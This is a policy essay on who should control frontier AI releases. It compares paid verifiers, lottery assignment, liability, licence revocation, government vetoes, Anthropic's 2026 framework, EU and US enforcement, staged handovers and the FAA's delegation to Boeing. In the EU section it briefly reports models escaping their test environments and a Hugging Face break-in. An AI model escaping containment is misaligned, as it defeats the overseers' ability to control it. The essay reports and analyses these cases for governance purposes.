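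Andersen had built its reputation over almost ninety years, and investors relied on its signature, but its reputation didn't protect them when it audited Enron, a client too important to lose. Supporters of licensed verifiers expect the market to provide this same protection. Enron is one case, and most audits end without a scandal, so we can't tell from it how often auditors give in to clients. But an AI verifier could be in a weaker position than Andersen, which had thousands of other clients. Only a handful of developers would be large enough to need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act, and losing one as a client could ruin a small firm.

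Congress responded in 2002 by giving the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, banning auditors from most consulting for their audit clients, and creating a public board to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. A comparable rule for AI would have the safety committee of the developer's board hire the verifier and would bar the verifier from doing other business with the developer.

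### Four ways to remove the incentive

An example with invented figures helps to compare the stronger remedies. Suppose a verifier doubts a developer's safety measures and must decide whether to approve them. The developer is worth $100 million in future fees, and there is a 50% chance that it will leave if the verifier refuses, so refusing has an expected cost of $50 million. If the verifier approves, there is a 5% chance that the model later fails and the government withdraws the verifier's licence, which would lose it $400 million in future business. Approving therefore has an expected cost of only $20 million, which gives the verifier a financial incentive to approve.

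| Arrangement | Cost of strictness | Cost of leniency | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $50 million | $20 million | Leniency |
| Common fund pays, but developer still chooses | $50 million | $20 million | Leniency |
| Verifier assigned by lot | Nothing | $20 million | Strictness |
| Developer chooses, but verifier owes $1 billion if the model fails | $50 million | $70 million | Strictness |
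| Developer chooses, but the chance of losing the licence is 15% | $50 million | $60 million | Strictness |

Pooled funding does nothing by itself in this example, because the developer can still send the money elsewhere. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs the audit research institute AVERI, has raised the idea of a pooled fund and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The selection rule addresses the main problem, which is the developer's power to choose its verifier. AVERI itself refuses cash from frontier developers, though it accepts free use of their models. A pooled fund could still help if independent trustees controlled it and chose the verifiers. If the developers controlled it, the fund would be open to the same criticism as FINRA, which already pools its members' fees.

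Assigning verifiers by lot removes their reward for pleasing a client. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much assignment by lot achieved alone. AI evaluators also have no agreed measurement of catastrophic risk that a second team could repeat, the way one did for pollution in Gujarat.

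A lottery also has practical drawbacks. It might assign a specialist in biological weapons to investigate whether a model deceives its developers, and each new verifier would need months to learn a company's systems. A regulator could reduce these problems by drawing from a list of qualified firms and keeping each one in place for several years. The list would still have to be long enough to make the draw meaningful.

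Liability would make a verifier pay for its mistakes, but the FRONTIER Act protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the victim was killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few nonprofits would check a frontier model, because one error could bankrupt them, and those that did might reject every model with any risk. But under the Act's protection, a verifier would owe no damages for carelessness. Capping liability at several times the verifier's fee would be a reasonable compromise, though liability alone would not guarantee careful work. Andersen was liable for its mistakes and had paid a $7 million penalty over another client's accounts only months before Enron collapsed.

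The AI Frontiers essay favours requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would lose money if they underestimated a danger, so they would have a reason to demand proper safeguards. LawAI compares this to fire insurance, where a company that covers a whole neighbourhood gains from making each house safer. Freedman and Hadfield point out that insurers have no trusted outside assessment on which to price catastrophic AI risk. Insurance might therefore need verifiers before it could replace them. It also covers losses only up to the policy limit, and no insurer could cover the largest disasters.

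The FRONTIER Act relies on licence withdrawal more than any other remedy, and Fathom praises the bill for it. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding that the verifier lost its independence, used obsolete methods or approved models whose risks turned out to be unacceptable. A verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This exception rewards early warnings, but it may also encourage verifiers to warn about everything. In the invented example, the threat of revocation starts to deter bad work once the chance of losing the licence passes 12.5%. To raise the chance that high, the government would have to catch bad work before a disaster, for instance by repeating some of the verifier's tests.

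A government also has to be willing to carry out the threat to withdraw a licence. Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. If there were only three licensed AI verifiers, withdrawing one licence would leave two to check every large developer, so an official might hesitate even when the evidence was strong. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand.

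## A regulator that can block or reverse a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that found an imminent danger could only refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The verifier is a private firm, and only a government can order a company to take a product off the market. Supporters of a public veto want an agency to have that power over every frontier model, not only in emergencies.

Part of their case is about consent. A developer's shareholders and customers accept some risk in return for a profit or a useful product, but a hospital that loses its records to an attacker who used the model never agreed to the risk and gets nothing for it. The hospital has no vote on the developer's board and no contract it could have refused, so its best hope of influencing the decision is through an elected government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to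 any safety regime that depends on which chief executive is in charge. Transformer concluded after the launch of GPT-5.5 that no frontier developer should be the one to decide.

Only law binds a company that doesn't want to be bound. Embedded evaluators, safety committees and the White House Accord all need the developer's agreement, and the developers most likely to refuse may be the ones that most need checking.

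A common rule also makes it easier for developers to be cautious. A developer that stops for more tests on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If the law makes the rival pass the same tests, the developer loses far fewer customers by waiting. The effect is weaker if the rival has already passed, and it disappears for customers in countries without such a law.

### Approval before release and withdrawal after it

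A regulator can intervene before or after a model is released. Under approval before release, a developer may not offer a model until the regulator agrees, which is how most countries treat new medicines. Under withdrawal, the developer decides whether to release the model, and the regulator can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, as with a faulty car.

Whether a regulator approves models before release or withdraws them afterward determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 20 simulated attacks on a power company, and experts disagree about whether it could do the same to a real one. If release requires approval, the model isn't released, because the developer can't show that it is safe enough. If the regulator can only withdraw models after release, the model stays on sale, because the regulator can't show that it is too dangerous.

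| | Approval before release | Withdrawal after release |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their case | The developer | The regulator |
| While they argue | The model stays off the market | The model stays in use |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | No release | No withdrawal |
| If the regulator does nothing | Depends on what the law says about missed deadlines | The model stays in use |
| Models that anyone can download | The regulator can stop them in time | The order comes too late |

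Approval is the only real protection against a dangerous model whose files people can copy. Withdrawal can deal with dangers that testing missed, such as a way around the safeguards that users discover a month after launch. A country could give its regulator both powers, but neither would cover internal deployment unless the law treated it as a release.

### Anthropic's request for a government veto

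The most detailed request for a government veto came from an AI developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing, with the government able to block or reverse a release if a model failed to meet high safety standards.

Until then Amodei had mainly supported transparency laws. He thought that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, reports that the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. On Amodei's account, the wait for evidence that Holden Karnofsky described in 2024 was over, at least for cyberattacks.

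Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse.

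The developer would test its own models first and publish a summary of the results. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, and publish a review, including whether it disagrees with the company's conclusions. To stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A government agency could eventually take over the evaluators' work.

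The framework sets out several ways to give an agency authority over releases, and under the main one it could act on four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe in spite of their safeguards.

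The third ground would have helped SecureBio, which got less time with Astra than OpenAI had agreed to. Under this proposal, a shortfall like that could itself be a reason to penalise the developer.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also suggests restraints on the agency. Legislators could require it to go to court for every remedy and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary measure that would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions through fast-track judicial review.

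The framework's details do not closely match Amodei's comparison with aircraft. It has no clear rule that a developer must wait for the evaluator or the agency before releasing a model. The fourth ground for a ban concerns models the company has already deployed, and the ban then applies to its next model. The proposal would therefore mostly let the agency withdraw models after release, with the burden of proof on the agency. The agency could not stop a training run.

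Barring the regulator from using its own judgement is also a large concession to developers. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that criminals are using a model in a way the evaluator never tested. If the reports are in order and neither the company nor the evaluator has found a significant risk, the regulator could not act on this information until a new assessment identified the risk. Legislators worried about abuse of the veto might accept that delay, but the veto's effectiveness would then depend on the evaluator's competence.

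On liability, the framework avoids the problem David Sacks raised, because compliance would give a developer no immunity and no favourable presumption in court.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment, and that most of what the plan needs to work does not exist yet.

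### Whether Anthropic is protecting its own position

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that already employs safety teams and lawyers can comply with new rules more easily than a challenger can. If an evaluation cost $20 million, it would equal 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $20 billion.

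Anthropic can answer that its thresholds exempt start-ups, university laboratories and most companies that build on other people's models. The companies still covered are already rich. The thresholds don't remove the advantage entirely, because a growing company would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. They also might not cover a small company that one day trains a dangerous model cheaply. The framework acknowledges this and suggests replacing the computing threshold with one based on what a model can do.

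Anthropic's motives matter less than whether the rules are public and apply to everyone. A company can sincerely propose a bad rule, or propose a good one that also serves its own interests.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union already has the power to withdraw AI models from the market. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has required makers of general-purpose models to meet duties such as keeping technical documentation since August 2025. The Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Since that date, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

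The Act gives the Commission a series of increasingly strong measures. It can ask for documents and other information. If the answers are inadequate, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may then open a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer binding commitments. If the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. The strongest measure is to require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The Commission need not take every step in order, but it would struggle to justify a recall in court without evidence from the earlier ones.

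Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recall as an option "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

In practice the Commission has asked questions. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the office had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor those models after release. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments,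 asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said investigations were possible and that requests for information always come first. As of October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

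The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents that worry it most. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore doubt whether it covers the Hugging Face break-in. A Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market, but no court has ruled on the question.

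### American review, voluntary on paper

In early May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering forming a group of officials and executives to work out how to vet new models before release. Hatheway noted that such a review would not necessarily let anyone block a model, and argued that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

At the time, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit formerly called the AI Safety Institute, was responsible for federal testing. The day after the Times report, it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says these had been renegotiated. All of this testing was voluntary, and Congress had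 never written CAISI's duties into law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warned that more money might therefore not give it the authority it needed.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. He signed a weaker version in private on 2 June, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes how the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

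The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still creates the government benchmark a compulsory scheme would need for telling when a model has become dangerous. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created a permit system without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

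On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department used an existing law to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

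The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* gives a 2018 export-control law as the most likely basis. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters for shipments of chip technology to China, but never this broadly. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to get round the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models.

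OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the two cases showed a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory approval in practice.

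The administration finished its review framework in August and kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that the big developers got a preview, while open-source developers were largely excluded. This arrangement favors large companies more clearly than anything in Anthropic's proposal does, because a challenger can at least prepare for a strict rule it can read.

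Meanwhile the testing centre lost some of its independence. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the June order took effect. The administration later renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then the Accord was the administration's most visible work on AI safety. On 3 December officials and the signatories agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

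The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would make federal review compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a covered model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

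| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No approval needed | Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| June executive order | In force, details secret | Voluntary review | No power |
| US export controls | Used in June against two models | Can require a licence for access by foreigners | Same |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Ban on further models after a violation | Restrictions in extreme cases |
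| American AI Security Act | Bill | NSA review, release allowed if the agency is late | No such power reported |

### Whether officials know enough and can keep up

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the American government lacks the talent to oversee frontier developers directly. In his view, the NSA can run some evaluations, and CAISI has good people but too little political backing. He wants officials to send private evaluators such as METR into the companies and then decide what to do with the findings, because supervising evaluators is easier than supervising a training run. But Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the American AI Security Act, thinks outside testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

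The two groups can both be right because they know different things. METR's staff understand how models misbehave and how developers work. The NSA knows which attacks would succeed against real targets, and it can't tell METR most of that. A regulator that combined their evidence would be in a better position than either group, but Anthropic's option of forbidding the agency to use its own assessment would discard half of that evidence.

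Delay is a serious problem when new models arrive weeks apart. If a developer had a new model ready every six weeks and each review took the full 60 days allowed by the American AI Security Act, the second model would be finished before the NSA had ruled on the first. The agency would have to review several models at once, or examine only what had changed since the last one. A regulator that can only withdraw models after release avoids this queue, but the public bears the risk while the regulator investigates.

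Amodei also writes, in a footnote about Anthropic's own safety rules, that a company following a fixed list of requirements can end up putting 95% of its compliance effort into things that barely matter while missing some of the biggest risks. A veto limited to four risks has the same problem. The limit protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but the agency could not act on a fifth risk until someone amended the list.

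### Whether a government would use a veto to punish

The James Madison Institute objects that a government that vets models before release would control a developer's access to revenue. An administration could use that control to extract concessions unrelated to safety, including over what a model may say.

The best evidence for this fear is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. But in April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend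 a designation made under a separate law, though Transformer reported that the court would still decide that case on the merits. The NSA was reportedly using an Anthropic model at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was a danger to national security.

The California ruling was provisional, and the designation restricted government business rather than public releases. Still, the case shows that officials can use a security power against a company they are in a dispute with, and that going to court gives the company only partial protection in the first months.

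The June export order is weaker evidence because the government's reasons are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified or vindictive. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out because of the earlier dispute. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon, an Anthropic investor that also makes its own models, had taken safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. But the administration restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks, so hostility to Anthropic can't explain everything.

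Supporters of a public veto can draw the opposite lesson from these cases, because the government hurt Anthropic without any law giving it a veto over AI models. It used powers that Congress had created for other purposes. After the June order, Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). If the government had to publish its grounds and companies could appeal quickly, a vindictive order would be easier to expose.

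They would do so only for orders issued under the new law. An administration that wanted to avoid giving reasons could keep using export controls, and Anthropic's framework does not prevent that. It might not even need a formal order. Leicht describes American AI policy as government by phone call, in which officials say what they want and companies comply because they do not want to risk the consequences of refusing. He doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic would endanger a stock-market listing by suing. To limit abuse, a law would have to make its own procedure the only way to block a model on safety grounds. It would also need a very fast appeal, since the June order lasted 18 days.

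### Credit Suisse and the power that nobody used

Pressure on a regulator can also work in the other direction, as when Trump dropped the stronger draft order in May. The collapse of the bank Credit Suisse shows that a regulator with strong legal powers can still fail to stop a company it knows is in trouble.

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) supervised Credit Suisse and could bar unfit managers or, as a last resort, withdraw the bank's licence. By its own count, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risk. It opened eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank in about a decade. The scandals continued, customers withdrew their money, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged an emergency sale to UBS, the country's other big bank. FINMA had prepared to restructure Credit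 Suisse by force, but the authorities judged that doing so might set off a wider financial crisis.

FINMA later argued that it had used its available legal powers and needed stronger ones, such as the power to impose fines. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame on the bank's managers but also criticised FINMA for granting relief from capital rules in 2017, which made the bank look stronger than it was. Both accounts suggest why FINMA could never credibly threaten to withdraw the bank's licence. It had too few options between writing another critical letter and closing a bank on which much of the economy depended.

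An AI regulator could be in the same position. Once hospitals, banks and government offices rely on a model, switching it off would itself cause harm, and the developer will say so. Approval before release avoids part of this problem because nobody depends on the model yet. The European Commission is better equipped than FINMA was, since it can fine a company or demand a specific fix long before it considers a recall. The Commission has also spent only four months asking questions, which is too short a time to conclude that it will leave its power unused.

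A law could make it harder for the regulator to do nothing by requiring it to publish a decision, with reasons, within a fixed time after an evaluator reports a serious danger. The American AI Security Act also sets a deadline, but if the NSA misses it, the developer may release the model and the agency does not have to explain why it did not object.

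## Transferring authority in stages

In a staged transfer, decision powers move from developers to a regulator one at a time, each when a condition published in advance is met. This is meant to avoid two problems. A regulator given a full veto now would rule on releases before anyone knew whether it could do so well, while developers who keep the decision until a regulator has proved itself may keep it for good.

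Authority can be transferred in stages in two directions. In a handover, the developer starts with the final say and gives up powers as outsiders prove competent. In a delegation, a public authority starts with the final say and lends parts of it to developers that earn its trust.

Whoever starts with the power to decide keeps it while the evidence is unclear, and so has little reason to help clear it up. Suppose that after five years, experts still can't agree on how to test whether a model will deceive its developer. A developer that was supposed to hand over release decisions once outsiders met certain conditions would still be making them, and so would an outside authority that was supposed to delegate them once developers met certain conditions.

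The starting point also matters when a transfer goes badly. An agency can cancel a power it has lent. An outsider that received its power under a contract with the developer may lose that power when the developer leaves the contract.

In the United States, developers already make these decisions, so they could begin handing them over without Congress. An agency could not delegate such decisions until Congress acted, because no American agency has a general power to approve releases.

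### From publication to contract to law

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a handover with three steps, which they call rungs. On the first rung, publication, a developer records each important decision before acting on it and names the person responsible. It publishes a map of who can stop what and who can override them. It also publishes how long it took to build and check each model, and a rule for which checks must be finished before the next big step. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for this rung at present. A developer could do all this without anyone's agreement and without revealing anything about what its models can do.

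In the second stage, a contract gives an outside supervisor the power to stop three kinds of action: starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computation, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). The supervisor's team works inside the company with an employee's access, but a pooled fund pays the team, and the company cannot dismiss the person who can stop these actions. A concern goes first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit for each step. The list of actions does not include withdrawing a model, disclosing an incident or restarting after a pause.

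The paper names the rules that such a contract needs but leaves most of the details to whoever drafts it.

| Subject | What the contract must provide | What the paper leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A standard of evidence for imposing a stop | How strong the evidence must be |
| Duration | A time limit, and a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend | The number of days |
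| Appeal | A fast right of appeal | Who hears it |
| Overrides | A public record of each one, with a name and a reason | Who may override a stop, and on what grounds |
| Inaction | A record and review of the supervisor's decisions not to act | Who does the reviewing |
| Access | A public record of every limit on what the supervisor can see | Which limits are acceptable |

The rule on overrides matters most. If the developer's board can override the supervisor's order to stop, the supervisor can only impose a well-publicised delay. That power could still be worth having, since few directors would want their names attached to an override that ended in disaster, but the contract has to specify whether it grants a delay or a veto.

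The paper is also inconsistent about the independent body at the top of the ladder. To extend an emergency stop, this body would have to judge technical evidence about a model. But the paper outlines a body of five to seven members that would only judge companies' answers to questions about who holds control. It would not inspect models and could not stop anything. Someone would have to give it technical staff and more power, or create a second body, before the contract could work.

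The stops on training and releases would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, because a developer that accepted them alone could fall behind its rivals. A treaty that needs a minimum number of ratifications works the same way. The paper doesn't specify the number. If there are six developers and the contract needs all six, any one of them can prevent it from taking effect. If it needs four, blocking it takes three refusals. If it needs only two, it can easily take effect, but the two that sign may face four rivals that nobody can stop.

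The authors admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A developer told to halt a model that took years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure the company or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to do business only with developers that accept supervision, and they expect this to keep willing companies under supervision. The third rung, law, would add licences, compulsory reporting and penalties for the other companies.

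Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends, and the first rung would create demand for such tools. As historical support, the authors list fifty older safeguards, from the football referee to the two-key rule for nuclear weapons, and argue that almost all of them began as a single rule. But they picked the examples themselves, and they say the list is not evidence that any of these arrangements would work for AI.

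A bigger weakness is that the paper sets no date or test for when a developer must move from publishing its map to signing a contract, so a developer could keep publishing every year and never sign.

### The New York clearing house

The closest precedent for the contract comes from banking. A clearing house is an association through which banks settle what they owe each other. Before the United States had a central bank, the one in New York also supervised its members, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount from a 1985 article by the economist Gary Gorton. When rumours spread about a bank, the clearing house examined it and published what it found. It could suspend or expel a bank that failed. Statutory supervision later replaced this arrangement.

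The case shows that competitors can give a shared body real power over them before any law requires it. But the banks had a strong reason to do so, because they owed each other money every day and a panic at one could spread to the others. Expulsion was a serious threat because it would cut a bank off from a service it needed.

AI developers have less reason to supervise each other. A rival's accident may damage the whole industry's reputation, but it may also bring them that rival's customers. No developer needs the others' cooperation to run a model, so expulsion from an association of developers would hurt much less. A cloud provider or an insurer is better placed to make a similar threat.

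Outside oversight was also slow to follow the clearing house, which opened in 1853. Congress did not create the Federal Reserve until 1913, after repeated banking panics.

### A handover that governments impose

A government can also take over decisions step by step without waiting for developers to agree. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, shows how each duty to inform the government could become a government power to refuse.

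| Subject | What developers do at first | What the government could do in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify it of a planned frontier run | Approve or refuse the run in advance |
| Security | Describe how they protect the model from theft | Set strict security standards |
| Data centres | Report the largest ones | Audit their use and inspect them |
| Release | Share the results of their own safety tests | Authorise or refuse release after independent tests |

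Belfield's scheme would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. A developer that refused to take part could lose the right to accumulate the advanced chips that frontier training requires. The scheme therefore addresses the problem of developers withdrawing, which the contract leaves unsolved.

Belfield's proposal also differs in what triggers each step. The government gains power as models become more capable and the risks rise, whether or not officials have shown they can use it well. Developers therefore couldn't delay the transfer by disputing the regulator's competence, but the regulator could receive a power it isn't ready for.

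Belfield's first steps build partly on the American reporting requirements that the Trump administration later cancelled. A new president can cancel a first step that depends on an executive order, which would also prevent the later steps that build on it.

### How aircraft makers came to certify their own planes

American aviation has used delegation for more than fifty years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an American-made aircraft before anyone can sell it in the country. Because the agency has limited staff, the law lets it delegate much of the checking to qualified people, including the manufacturer's own employees.

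About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work as the FAA's authorised representatives. Boeing paid them and, under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, also appointed and managed them. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep anything new or safety-critical for itself. It also remained responsible for the final finding that an aircraft met the rules.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this division of work failed. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

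The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor. The FAA at first kept the review of important MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, or one for every 33 Boeing representatives, and only six of its 24 engineers were senior. Several times, the representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of them said they had experienced undue pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

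The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the rules did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The Senate Commerce Committee, in an investigation begun under a Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

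Delegation had a much better record before the MAX. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines operated more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Delegation worked for familiar technology and failed on an unfamiliar part that the FAA should have reviewed itself. This is a reason to worry about delegation in AI, where each frontier model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked. A developer's good record with one model is therefore weaker evidence about the next.

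The FAA could legally have taken the MCAS work back at any time. But an international review of the MAX's certification, commissioned by the FAA, warned that the agency's engineers may have been too little involved to judge whether the plane met the rules. An authority that starts with every power can still lose the skill to use it if it delegates too much for too long.

### What Congress changed, and how Boeing got a power back

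Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains. After the crashes, Congress tightened the system but kept delegation. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law in December 2020, provided for an expert review of manufacturers' delegated powers and covered FAA oversight staff and the disclosure of safety-critical information. Manufacturers must also run safety management systems that let employees report problems confidentially, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Division V*. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* adds that the law gave the FAA more resources for safety staff and whistleblowers more protection.

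The FAA also took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for two aircraft models and later returned it in stages. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* reports that the agency stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft on alternating weeks, while the FAA (2025) carried out extra surveillance of Boeing's production. After eight months, the agency reported "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and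 787 aircraft.

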